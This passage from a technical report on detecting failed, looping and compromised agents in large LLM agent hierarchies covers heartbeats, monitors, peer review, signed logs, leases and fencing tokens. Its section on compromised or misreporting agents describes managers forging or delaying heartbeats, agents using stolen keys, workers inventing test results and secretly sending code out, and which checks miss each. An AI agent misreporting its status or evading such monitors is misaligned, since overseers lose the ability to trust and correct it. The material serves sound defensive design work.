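2. It adds one to its counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message.
3. Every heartbeat contains the current value of the counter.
4. If the counter has not risen for 13 minutes and the worker has a task in the state "working" or "retrying", the server marks the worker as "stalled" and notifies the observers.
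5. The first heartbeat with a higher value clears the mark.

At about 14:23, the server would list the worker whose tool call hung at 14:10 as stalled. Only the server assigns that state, so an agent must not report itself as stalled.

The threshold has to exceed the longest healthy step. Thirteen minutes is suitable if the program stops every tool call after 12 minutes, as suggested for the long test runs. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the tools took longer than 3.2 minutes in one step out of a hundred, so a threshold of 3.2 minutes could produce about 15,000 false stalls a day among 512 such workers. Gosmar and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task, because generating an image or a 3D model takes far longer than generating text.

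Some agents make no progress because they are correctly waiting. A worker that needs permission to delete a database may wait all night for a person's approval. The draft exempts tasks that are waiting for approval, for input, for their turn in a queue or for another agent to finish delegated work. Without the last exemption, the server would regularly mark leads as stalled, since they spend most of their time waiting for their sub-leads.

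The exemptions can also hide a deadlock. Suppose a worker asks its sub-lead which version of a library to use and sets its task to "input-required". The sub-lead has marked the task as "delegated" and reads nothing from the worker except a finished result. Both keep waiting and sending heartbeats, and neither state counts as a stall. A maximum task duration would eventually expose this, because the server may mark a task that exceeds it as timed out. But like the controller's deadline for a lead, that limit would have to be several hours. The controller could find the deadlock faster if each waiting agent named the agent it is waiting for, because it could then check for cycles. The draft's activity code "waiting-peer" does not identify the peer, so the operator would have to add this information.

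The counter also covers the whole agent, which may have several tasks. If a sub-lead is advancing on one task and stuck on another, its counter keeps rising and the server does not detect the stuck task.

### A worker that loops

The counter's main limitation is that it rises even when a worker makes no progress. The worker with the failing test asks the model for a fix, applies it, runs the test, sees it fail, undoes the fix and starts again. Under the draft's rule, each model call and each tool call adds one to the counter. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average step, which combines one model call with its tool calls, took 28.3 seconds. At that rate, the worker would add at least 2,000 to its counter in eight hours. The server would list it as healthy throughout, although its service would be no closer to completion.

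The operator could count results instead of steps. For this worker, the count could be the highest number of tests that have passed in any one run so far. That number does not fall when the worker temporarily breaks something, and it does not rise while the worker is stuck in a loop. The threshold would have to be longer, because a healthy worker may read code for an hour before another test passes. The measure also has to suit the task, since a worker that writes documentation has no tests to count.

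A monitor can also look for repetition. If a worker runs the same command and gets the same output five times, it is probably looping. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) introduced loops and other faults into runs and tested a statistical monitor on them. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the collection of runs. In a separate live test with five looping agents, a loop check ended every run after 10 steps, whereas the runs had previously continued to step 30. At 28.3 seconds per step, the check stopped each run after about 5 minutes instead of 14. Loops in which the agent tries a slightly different fix each time are harder to recognize because they can look like an ordinary search for a solution.

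### Liveness probes and watchdogs

Kubernetes checks containers with liveness probes. At regular intervals it sends the program a request or runs a command in its container, and after several failures in a row it restarts the container. A readiness probe works the same way, but a failure only stops new requests from reaching the program. Gosmar and colleagues consider such probes appropriate for the processes that host agents. However, a probe returns only yes or no, so it cannot show that an agent is waiting for approval, has used up its token budget or has reached its model provider's rate limit.

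An operator could make the probe fail when the progress counter stops rising. Kubernetes would then restart a worker whose tool call had hung, without involving the controller. But if the model provider stopped responding, the counters of all 512 workers would stop, and Kubernetes would restart them all. The workers would lose any work that existed only in their context, and restarting them would not bring the provider back.

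Huang and colleagues report that such restarts caused an outage in an Azure storage system. One server was running out of space, but a bug kept this information from reaching the program that allocates data to servers. The program kept sending new data to the server, which repeatedly crashed and restarted. After several rounds, a failure detector classified the server as beyond repair and removed it. This left less space on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

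A watchdog tests a program in more detail than a probe because it runs small versions of the operations the program depends on. For a migration worker, it could write a short file to the working directory, acquire and release a lock, and send the model a one-word request. If writing the file takes a minute, the watchdog has found a failing disk that a simple probe would miss, and it can report which operation failed. These checks are laborious to write by hand and become outdated when the program changes, so OmegaGen, a research tool from 2020, generates watchdogs from the program's own code.

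This approach suits the ordinary code around the model, including the work loop, the tools and the connections to other services. It cannot cover an agent's plan, because the model creates the plan during the run and not in the code. A watchdog would find nothing wrong with the looping worker, because all its operations succeed.

### Peer review of results

MeshHeal, the system by Chen and colleagues, detects degraded agents from the quality of their output. The agents have no central manager. Each solves the part of a task that matches its abilities and passes the rest on. Before anyone uses an output, other agents with the same abilities review it:

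1. One reviewer scores the output three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and MeshHeal takes the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores differ widely, or if the agent is already under observation, two reviewers score the output, exchange their reasons and score it again. The average of their second scores replaces the median.
3. If the final score is 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write a replacement, and the task continues with that.
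4. The score of the original output goes into the record of the agent that produced it.

A low score may simply mean that the task was hard. MeshHeal therefore measures how far an agent's score falls below the recent scores of healthy peers on the same kind of work, and averages the last eight of these shortfalls. It then compares this average x̄ with the range among healthy peers:

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10)

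Here m is the median of the healthy peers' average shortfalls, and p₂₅ is their 25th percentile. When z is at least 1.2, two reviewers check every output of the agent. If z is at least 2 twice in a row, the agent receives no more ordinary work. After every ten tasks it becomes eligible for a trial task, so it can return if it has recovered.

The main experiment used six agents and questions from three standard benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. After 252 questions, two of the agents switched from a model with 120 billion parameters to one with 1 billion, while everything else about them stayed the same. Another 252 questions followed. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, with five runs on each:

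| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy while two agents were degraded | Tokens per question while degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Symphony, the best of the other systems, has several groups of agents solve each question and then vote. MeshHeal's advantage in accuracy is small and depends on the models. With another pair of models, Symphony was slightly ahead, at 78.6% against 78.2%. MeshHeal used at most slightly more than half as many tokens as Symphony with every pair, so its token saving is more consistent than its accuracy advantage.

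AutoGen's result is the most relevant to hierarchies because AutoGen was the only system compared in which every question had to pass through a manager. That manager was one of the two degraded agents, and accuracy fell by 36 percentage points, although the manager would have sent every heartbeat on time.

In a second experiment, which used only mathematics questions, MeshHeal excluded one degraded agent after 8 questions on average and the other after 12. In larger networks of up to 576 agents, a third of them degraded, it excluded every degraded agent. When the researchers replaced the comparison between peers with a fixed minimum score, the system still excluded both degraded agents but, with one pair of models, also excluded all four healthy ones.

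The degradation in these tests was severe. In an audit, reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents 0.08. If healthy peers vary little, a shortfall of about 0.8 gives a z of around 8, which is four times the threshold for exclusion. Under the same conditions, an agent whose scores fell by only 0.1 would have a z of about 1, which is too low to trigger even closer observation. A worker that makes a few more mistakes than usual in each service could therefore go undetected indefinitely.

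In the experiments, every ability also always had two healthy agents. If a provider replaced the model behind all the agents with a worse one, every score would fall together, so no agent would stand out from its peers, and the reviewers would be worse too. An operator could check for this by occasionally giving the agents a task with a known answer, much as the test agent checks the status server.

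MeshHeal's detector needs at least three comparable outputs from an agent. Each of the 512 workers delivers one service, so most would not produce enough evidence for it. Reviewing single outputs would still work. To find persistent degradation, the controller could pool the scores of all workers that share a model, a software version or a machine.

### Completion checks and behavioural monitors

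Some bad results are easy to catch. In 30 runs without introduced faults, Dubey found 11 failures. Seven were silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line check for a last step that is empty or consists only of a tool call caught all seven with no false alarms. In the migration, such a worker would sign off properly, and the roster would list it as finished. The server should therefore accept a sign-off as successful only if it has received a result.

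Three of the other failures were made-up counts, and the last was an answer that its sources did not support. Dubey tried to catch these with monitors that learn from healthy runs what an agent's steps normally look like, including the text of each step, the tools it uses and how long it takes. The main monitor predicts the next step and measures how far the actual one deviates. It then adds up these deviations:

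S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the deviation from healthy runs at step t, κ is an allowance for normal variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold. If κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 5, a single deviation of 3 raises S_t from zero to 2.5, and it returns to zero after five steps with no deviation. A deviation of 1 at every step raises S_t by 0.5 each time and causes an alarm at the eleventh step.

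This method works for faults that change an agent's behaviour for a while, such as loops and sudden changes of goal. It caught only one of the three made-up counts. An agent that invents a number takes much the same steps as one that looks it up. A version calibrated on runs with the same settings also raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Dubey planned a larger test of made-up results and set a minimum of ten cases in advance, but only two occurred in 55 runs, so he draws no conclusion about detection.

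The monitors also need separate training for each system. One trained on agents using a Qwen model performed no better than chance on agents using a Llama model, although the tasks and tools were the same. On a public benchmark of agent runs, the main monitor caught only 4.8% of failures with a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, so the sum had little time to grow.

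Checks that recompute part of the answer did much better. Dubey's tasks ended in a total that the agent had to calculate from the results of its tool calls. One check recalculates the total from those results, and another confirms that the agent made all the required calls:

| | Checks | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 96% | 54% |
| False alarms on healthy runs | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |

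Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so he tested the same checks again on 120 new runs. They caught 93% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They also caught all 26 made-up results in runs designed to provoke them. The equivalent for the migration is to rerun each service's tests on a separate machine and confirm that every required file has changed. These checks will still pass if a worker has misunderstood the task and written tests to match.

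The tests used mostly simulated tools, small Qwen and Llama models, and one older commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. More capable agents may fail less often and less visibly. Dubey also notes that none of these methods can detect a wrong but plausible value from a tool, because that requires a second source.

A monitor that examines agents one at a time may miss a misunderstanding between them. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, therefore train a monitor on the log of an entire group of agents and use it to look for runs that differ from the normal pattern. They acknowledge that the monitor does not explicitly model failures to verify a task's result. Such a failure may show up only indirectly, for example in an unusual number of tokens. More logging would not necessarily help. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90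 studies, concluded that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence.

### The cost of judging outputs

Heartbeats and progress counters require no model calls, but judging output usually does. Dubey states that having a second model judge every step costs more than the agent itself. If the 512 workers completed 3,050 steps a day each, as estimated earlier, the costs would be roughly as follows:

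| Check | Cost for the migration |
|---|---|
| Heartbeats with a progress counter, all 584 agents | 5 million small messages a day |
| Dubey's monitor on every step | 23 minutes of processor time a day |
| A model that judges every step | 1.6 million model calls a day |
| Three review scores after every 100 steps | 47,000 model calls a day |
| Three review scores for each finished service | 1,536 model calls in total |

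Reviewing only finished services costs little, but a worker that misunderstood its task in the first ten minutes may waste a whole day. A reviewer that checks the work every 100 steps would catch the mistake within about 50 minutes, if it can recognize the mistake in unfinished code. Each review of a large service also costs far more than a review of a short benchmark answer, because the reviewer has to read much more.

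Judges also make mistakes. When Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, it caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases of an agent drifting from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which a tool had returned corrupted content. Dubey's monitor caught all the corrupted content in the same runs, so the two can complement each other.

Suppose this judge reviewed each finished service once and 5% of the 512 services, or about 26, were bad. It would flag about 39 services, 14 of them bad and 25 good. A person could examine all 39, but the other 12 bad services would pass.

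## Heartbeats from compromised or misreporting agents

A heartbeat is useful evidence only if it comes from the agent it names and its contents are true. An attacker who takes over an agent, for example through a prompt injection, can send heartbeats that fail either condition. Heartbeats can also be false without an attacker, because a manager's model may generate a report that all eight of the manager's workers are running without having checked.

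### Heartbeats relayed by a dishonest manager

Suppose the third lead relays the heartbeats of the 72 agents below it, and one of its workers crashes at 14:20. If the heartbeats are unsigned, the lead can keep reporting the worker as live every 10 seconds, and the controller cannot tell that they are false. The lead could also invent heartbeats for all 72 agents. Greve and de Lima point out in *A Time-Free Byzantine Failure Detector for Dynamic Networks* that without authentication a single faulty process can impersonate all the others.

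Digital signatures prevent a lead agent from inventing or altering its workers' heartbeats. Each worker signs its heartbeats with a private key that the lead does not have, and the controller checks them with the matching public key. This check works even if another agent relayed the message. The lead could still record a valid heartbeat and resend it, so each heartbeat contains a counter, and the controller accepts only numbers higher than the last.

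However, the lead can get around the counter by storing heartbeats and releasing them slowly. Suppose that from 14:00 it passes on one of the worker's heartbeats every 24 seconds, just within the 25-second timeout. By 14:20 the worker has sent 120 heartbeats and the lead has released 50. If the worker stops then, the other 70 last another 28 minutes, so the worker appears live until 14:48.

A fresh challenge limits this delay:

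1. Every 10 seconds the controller publishes a new random number, which the managers pass down.
2. Each agent signs its next heartbeat together with the latest number it has received.
3. The controller accepts the heartbeat only if it contains one of the last two numbers.

Nobody can predict the numbers, so an accepted signature is at most 20 seconds old, and stored heartbeats can't hide a crash for longer than that. The extra computation is small. In 2007 tests of PeerReview, a system described below, signing and checking two messages took about 1.5 milliseconds. At that speed, 58.4 heartbeats a second would take less than 5% of one processor's time.

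The lead can now only withhold or delay heartbeats. If it withholds them, the controller suspects the workers as it would after any silence, but cannot tell whether they have crashed or the lead is blocking their messages. The lead can also withhold one healthy worker's heartbeats to get that worker replaced. If workers send heartbeats directly to the status server, the lead cannot withhold or delay them unless it also controls the workers' network connection.

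The Agent Status Protocol (Gosmar et al.) recommends giving each agent its own bearer token, a secret string that the agent includes in every request. This is adequate when the agent connects directly to the server over an encrypted connection. But a manager that relays the whole request can read the token and reuse it, so relayed heartbeats need signatures. The draft recommends signing events when no single component checks credentials on arrival.

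### When the manager can use the workers' keys

All of this assumes that the lead cannot use its workers' private keys. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov state the same assumption in *The Fault Detection Problem*, noting that an agent that reveals its key lets others send messages in its name.

The assumption that only a worker has access to its key can easily fail in an agent hierarchy. A lead that starts its own workers may also create their keys. If they share a host, it may be able to read the keys from a configuration file or from the workers' memory. The lead can then answer every fresh challenge correctly for all 72 agents, even after they have all crashed. A valid signature shows only that something with access to the key is running, which may be the lead itself.

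The platform should therefore create the keys and give each one only to the worker it belongs to. Separate containers or user accounts can keep workers' keys from a manager on the same host, provided the manager has no administrator rights. Separate machines give stronger protection. The worker's own model and tools should also have no access to the key, because a prompt injection could otherwise make the worker reveal it. The ordinary program around the model can sign the heartbeats.

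If the operator cannot isolate the keys, the controller should count all the agents on that host as a single source, because seventy-two valid signatures from one compromised machine are no better evidence than one signature.

### What a signature does not prove

A signature shows which key signed a message and that the message has not changed since. With a fresh challenge, it also shows roughly when the message was signed, but it does not show that the message is true. A compromised worker can sign "all tests passed" without running any tests and raise its progress counter without doing any work. Gosmar and colleagues state that no liveness mechanism alone can reveal such an agent.

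Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) define a detector for "muteness", a fault in which a process stops sending the messages its algorithm requires but may still send "I am alive" messages. The detector therefore has to time the required messages. In the migration, the operator could require every worker to submit its current code once an hour. A worker that sends only heartbeats would then count as mute, even if its progress counter rose quickly.

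A mute process may eventually be caught, but *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) explicitly states that a node that keeps sending all the required messages is not mute, even if their contents are wrong. A compromised worker could therefore submit useless code every hour without counting as mute.

Byzantine fault detectors cover more kinds of misbehaviour. Malkhi and Reiter (1997), in *Unreliable intrusion detection in distributed computations*, introduced a detector that flags corrupted processes but can miss some and flag healthy ones. They showed that processes can still reach consensus if the detector has certain properties.

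Haeberlen and Kuznetsov later determined which faults such detectors can find in an asynchronous system where the only evidence is signed messages. They divide all faults into four classes:

- A **commission** fault means that an agent sends messages that no correct agent would send. The signed messages themselves prove it.
- An **omission** fault means that an agent does not send a required message. As with a crash, others can suspect the fault but never prove it.
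- An **ambiguous** fault means that the correct agents know something is wrong but cannot tell whether any of the agents under suspicion is responsible.
- A **non-observable** fault leaves the correct agents with nothing that contradicts a run without faults.

Only the first two can be detected. In an example adapted from theirs, two workers each run 10 tests and report to their sub-lead how many passed, and the sub-lead reports a total of 23. Only 20 tests were run, so at least one of the three is at fault, but the controller cannot tell which. If the sub-lead has to forward the workers' signed reports, the controller can check them. Reports of 8 and 5 would prove that the sub-lead is at fault, while a report of 13 would prove that the worker who signed it is.

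Detecting omissions also takes more messages than detecting commission faults. If up to 10 of the 584 agents may be faulty and the agents check each other, the worst case is 34 messages per original message for omissions and 12 for commission faults.

The definition of a Byzantine fault depends on the algorithm, but an AI agent has no exact specification of its next message. The operator therefore has to write rules, such as one that allows a worker to submit only one final version of its service.

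### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a working detector of this kind. Every agent keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, and other agents, called witnesses, check it:

1. For each new entry, the agent computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the entry's contents and the previous hash.
2. It signs the latest hash and sends it with each message. The receiver returns a signed hash of its own log, so each side has proof that the other logged the message.
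3. Receivers forward these signed hashes to the sender's witnesses, who request the log and check that it matches all of them.
4. The witnesses replay the logged inputs through a trusted copy of the agent's software and compare the outputs with the log.

In symbols, the hash of entry *k* is

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

where H is the hash function, s_k is the entry's sequence number, t_k its type, c_k its contents, and ‖ joins the parts together. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so the log no longer matches the hashes that the agent has already signed. An agent that keeps two versions of its log, one for each of two partners, fails the same check.

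If the witnesses find a contradiction, PeerReview marks the agent as "exposed", and anyone can verify the evidence. If the agent does not answer a request, PeerReview only marks it as "suspected" until it answers. PeerReview never exposes a correct agent and never suspects one forever. In a test on an email system, three faulty nodes falsely claimed that a stored item did not exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first wrong answer.

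The replay requires deterministic software, which always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Language models are usually not deterministic, but the program around a model can log each of its replies as an input, much as PeerReview handles random numbers and timing. The replay then checks whether the program handled those replies correctly.

The replay finds no fault when a worker follows a prompt injection, because the worker's program passes the injected text to the model and carries out the reply exactly as designed. The log does preserve the injected text for a later investigation. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly observe that an action may violate a protocol's intent without breaking any of its rules.

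A log also cannot show whether an agent recorded its external inputs truthfully. The paper's example is a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, a worker can log a test result that the test program never produced, and the log will not reveal this unless the test program signs its results with its own key.

| Fault in a worker | Signed heartbeats | Muteness detector | PeerReview |
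|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Suspected | Suspected | Suspected |
| Sends heartbeats but ignores requests | Missed | Suspected | Suspected |
| Signs two different final versions | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Invents a test result | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the test program signs its results |
| Follows a prompt injection | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the worker breaks a written rule |
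| Secretly sends code to an outsider | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless its log shows it |

PeerReview also needs at least one honest witness for each faulty agent. If up to 10% of the 584 agents may be compromised, each agent needs 59 witnesses to guarantee an honest one. With six randomly chosen witnesses per agent, the chance that even one agent has only compromised witnesses is below 0.1%. Witnesses add considerable traffic. In the email system, five per node raised the average from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second. For systems with a single owner, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using a few dedicated machines as witnesses instead. A company that runs all its agents can do this with machines that the agents cannot access.

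### Outside observations and revoked credentials

The Agent Status Protocol relies on other components to report what a compromised agent conceals. The server records who made each report and with which credential, and it should show the agent's own statements separately from what other components observe.

For restrictions, the draft goes further and gives outside reports precedence over an agent's own. Suppose a sentinel that screens messages suspects that a worker has received a prompt injection. The sentinel sets the worker's governance state to "under-review". A coordinator compares this with other evidence and changes the state to "quarantined", or back to "normal" if the alarm was false. The worker can't clear either restriction by reporting that it is normal. An operator can clear a restriction set by a sentinel, but not vice versa.

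This protection does not cover the "crashed" and "unreachable" states, which end as soon as the agent sends a new event. That is reasonable for a crash, but it lets anyone with a stolen credential make a dead worker appear live again.

Outside observers can also send false reports. A compromised lead could report its healthy workers as crashed, and an attacker with a stolen sentinel credential could quarantine agents throughout the hierarchy. Under the draft, only agents with specially authorized credentials can make such reports, so the operator should issue as few of these credentials as possible. Signed logs can help when two agents accuse each other, as Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel had already proposed in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several peers together should be able to override an agent's statement about its own health.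 If peers can do this, those on the same host should count as one.

When an agent is in quarantine, the operator may revoke the credential it uses to report to the server. The server then rejects the agent's events and, after the usual timeout, marks the agent unreachable. This only stops the reports; the agent may still be running with working credentials for the code repository and other tools, so the operator has to revoke those too. The draft does not specify how to issue, replace or revoke credentials. If a compromised lead could read its workers' keys, the operator has to replace all of those keys.

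### Records that the agent does not write

The draft lets heartbeats include the number of tokens an agent has used and what they cost, but the agent reports these figures itself. Better evidence comes from records the agent cannot change, such as the model provider's usage data, the platform's measurements of processor time, and the network's traffic logs.

At the earlier average of 28.3 seconds per step, a worker makes about 127 model calls an hour. If its progress counter suggests normal work but the provider has recorded only three calls, the counter is probably false. A similar check against the platform's records can reveal a lead that uses stolen keys to imitate crashed workers, because those workers would have no running process. Network logs can reveal some faults that no other agent could observe. If a worker sends five gigabytes to an unknown address, the controller has grounds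 to investigate even if every message the worker sends to its sub-lead is correct. This is consistent with Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's result, which applies only where signed messages are the sole evidence.

These records have to identify individual agents. If the 64 workers in one branch share an account with the model provider, one idle worker reduces the total by only 1.6%, which is too little to notice. The records also don't show what the computing time was used for, so a worker that uses its usual amount on an attacker's task looks normal.

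### How far liveness monitoring helps

A compromised worker trying to avoid detection has a strong reason to send its heartbeats on time. A timely heartbeat is then about as likely from a compromised worker as from a healthy one, so it barely changes the probability that the worker is compromised.

Liveness monitoring can still limit what a compromised agent hides about other agents. With signed heartbeats, fresh challenges and isolated keys, a compromised manager cannot make a crashed worker appear live for long, and it cannot silence a healthy worker without raising a suspicion. Monitoring also detects when a sentinel has stopped, which is useful because an attacker may try to stop the sentinel first.

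Heartbeats can occasionally reveal a stolen key. If the platform has stopped a worker and freshly signed heartbeats still arrive in its name, somebody else is using its key. Two different heartbeats with the same run number and counter value are another warning, because a correct worker never signs both. An attacker who controls the only running copy of the worker produces neither warning.

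## What the controller does when it suspects a failure

A suspicion does no harm until somebody acts on it, usually by giving the task to another agent. Suppose a worker starts a script at 14:30:00 that runs tests for nine minutes, merges code into the shared repository and pays a $200 licence fee. The worker sends no heartbeats while the script runs, so the status server marks it as suspected at 14:30:25 and its sub-lead starts a replacement. At 14:39 the script merges the code and pays the fee. Half an hour later the replacement merges its own version and pays the fee again.

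A longer timeout would make such cases rarer but could not rule them out. The sub-lead needs a way to replace the worker without causing lasting harm, even if the worker is still running.

### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. They used it for files cached on client machines. Before changing a file, the server waited until each client with a lease on it had agreed or that client's lease had expired, so a crashed client delayed the change by a few seconds at most. In an agent hierarchy, a lease can give an agent permission to act on a task. The controller renews the lease in its reply to each heartbeat. An agent that receives no reply must stop acting when the lease expires, and the controller can then reassign the task without hearing from the agent. The node Leases in Kubernetes are different because they only record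 heartbeats.

Both sides have to measure the same period, and their clocks may differ. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow:

1. If the agent's clock is slow, it reaches 60 seconds after 60 / 0.99 ≈ 60.6 seconds of real time.
2. If the controller's clock is fast, it shows 60.6 × 1.01 ≈ 61.2 seconds at that moment.

The controller must therefore wait 61.2 seconds on its own clock before it reassigns the task. If it waited only 60, both agents could have permission for up to 1.2 seconds. The opposite errors are harmless, because an agent with a fast clock stops early. The agent should count from when it asked for the renewal, and the controller should count from when it replied, so that a slow message can only shorten the agent's term.

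If the third lead renews its lease at 14:20:00 and then crashes, the controller suspects it at 14:20:25 but cannot safely replace it until 14:21:01. A controller that crashes must still honour the leases it granted before the crash. According to Gray and Cheriton, the easiest way is to remember the longest term it has granted and wait that long after restarting.

The worker with the nine-minute call cannot renew a 60-second lease before it expires. A 13-minute lease would cover the call, but after a real crash the service would be idle for more than 13 minutes. As with heartbeats, the best option is a work loop that renews the lease during a call until the call reaches an enforced time limit.

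### Fencing tokens

A lease works only if the agent checks it, and this worker's lease expires during a tool call. Having the script check the lease just before it merges the code would not be enough, as Kleppmann (2016) explains, because a program can pause between the check and the write, for example while its language runtime frees memory. The network can also delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, it delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

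Kleppmann recommends a fencing token, a number that increases every time an agent receives the lease. The resource itself checks the number:

1. The original worker holds the lease on its service with token 33.
2. The lease expires, and the replacement receives token 34.
3. The replacement writes to the repository with token 34, and the repository stores that number.
4. At 14:39 the script tries to merge with token 33. The repository rejects the merge because it has already accepted a higher number.

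This protects the code however long the worker was paused, because the repository compares two numbers and doesn't use a clock. But if the replacement has written nothing by 14:39, the highest number in the repository is still 33, and the paused worker's merge succeeds. The sub-lead can prevent this by registering token 34 with the repository before it starts the replacement.

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a similar mechanism at Google. A lock holder can request a "sequencer", which contains the lock's name and generation number, and attach it to the requests it sends to a file server. The file server can compare the sequencer with the lock service's current record or with the latest sequencer it has received, but only the first check closes the same gap. Burrows found such checks easy to add to an existing system. Each write request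 needs one more parameter, and the file server needs an if-statement that rejects old numbers.

The tokens must never decrease. A single controller can keep a counter on disk, but several copies of a controller would have to agree on each number, which again requires consensus.

Some tasks don't need this protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save work from locks that keep data correct. If two agents search the web for the same answer, the only harm is that the company pays for extra tokens.

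Fencing also requires the resource to check tokens. A company can add the check to its own repository, but an outside payment provider has no record of which token is current. The company could route payments through a gateway that holds the payment credentials and checks the tokens. The gateway would stop the script's payment at 14:39, but it could not recall a payment it had forwarded just before the token changed.

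### Terminating the suspect

A system can also make its suspicions true by removing the processes it suspects. In Isis, a toolkit from the late 1980s, a membership protocol removes a suspected process from every group it belongs to. As Chandra and Toueg explain, applications cannot distinguish this from a real crash, so they never see the failure detector make a mistake. However, every mistake removes a healthy process, and enough of them can shut the system down. The version of Isis current in 1996 waited more than 10 seconds before suspecting a process.

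*Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes a detector that also kills suspected components but gathers better evidence first. Falcon places small monitors, called spies, in the application, the operating system, the program that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. Many crashes are easy to detect from close by; a crashed program, for example, disappears from the operating system's process list. If a spy's evidence is inconclusive, it kills the smallest component that could be at fault and reports the failure only after confirming the kill. When a whole machine is suspect, Falcon switches off that machine's network port.

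| Injected failure | Median detection time |
|---|---|
| The application's spy reports a fault | 76 ms |
| A virtual machine exits | 160 ms |
| A physical machine drops off the network | 197 ms |
| An operating system hangs or crashes | 197–207 ms |
| An application crashes | 369 ms |

Application crashes took longest because Java needed several hundred milliseconds to shut down. Ordinary detectors with timeouts of about 5 or 10 seconds were roughly ten times slower. Falcon falls back on a five-minute timeout for failures that its spies miss.

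Leners and colleagues also tested Falcon under seven kinds of heavy load or delay in which nothing had failed. Falcon correctly did nothing in five of them. One of these was a hung system call, which Falcon tolerated because it measures the processor time an application has used rather than elapsed time. In the other two, it killed a healthy virtual machine when several were competing for memory and, in 4 of 15 runs, a healthy physical machine during a flood of network traffic. All the tests ran on three machines, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in production.

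In the migration, the sub-lead could ask the hosting platform to stop the silent worker, then wait for confirmation that the process has ended before starting a replacement. Doing this at 14:30:30 would prevent both the merge and the payment but would also destroy a healthy worker's context. The sub-lead should therefore first check with the platform whether the test run is still active.

Killing a worker cannot recall requests it has already sent, and it does not stop jobs the worker started on other machines. If the network is cut, the controller cannot confirm the kill, and Falcon waits until the connection returns. A lease is more useful in that case because it expires without requiring a message.

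### Actions that must not happen twice

Suppose the platform stops the worker at 14:39:02 and nobody knows whether the payment request has gone out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, records each external action before starting it. If there is no record after a crash, the action never began. If the record shows that the runtime had not yet passed the request on, the runtime can cancel it. Otherwise the outcome remains unknown until a receipt or some other check settles it. The runtime never treats a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action did not happen.

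The replacement can cause a second payment even if it first looks for the payment and pays only when it finds none. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves this with an argument much like the one about crashed and slow agents. The original request may be lost, or it may take effect only after the replacement has looked. The replacement finds no payment in either case, so any rule that makes it pay when the request is lost also causes a second payment when the request is late.

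An idempotency key solves this problem. The sender attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the service carries out only one request with that identifier. If the replacement reuses the original worker's key, the later request has no effect. The key has to come from the task, for example "licence fee for service 214", because a replacement that made up its own key would pay again. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes such keys and also recommends logging every model output and tool response. An agent that repeats a task usually produces different output, so a restarted agent should read the logged results up to the point of failure and continue from there.

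In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these measures by interrupting tool calls. A runtime with idempotency keys, an action log and a check of what had happened repeated none of 200 actions, while each simpler version repeated 117. Without the check, the runtime still caused no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 cases where it crashed after an action had taken effect.

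Recovery can do harm even when it repeats no action. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. The estimated rate is 24.6% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. An idempotency key would not prevent the rest, which deleted user data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. These agents were continuing their own work. A replacement has less information about what its predecessor did and could easily do worse, so it should receive a record of the completed actions before it starts.

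### Late results

The original worker may also return its result after its sub-lead has reassigned the service to another worker. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a job dispatcher that numbers every assignment. If a worker misses its deadline, the manager offers the job again under a higher attempt number. The manager accepts a result only if the job is still assigned to the worker that sent it, under the same attempt number. The database checks this in the same statement that stores the result, so the assignment cannot change between the two steps.

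The deadlines are also stored in the database, so they survive a manager restart. At first, a restarted manager checked the deadlines before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so it reassigned jobs that were already finished. The developer added a five-second delay to make this less likely.

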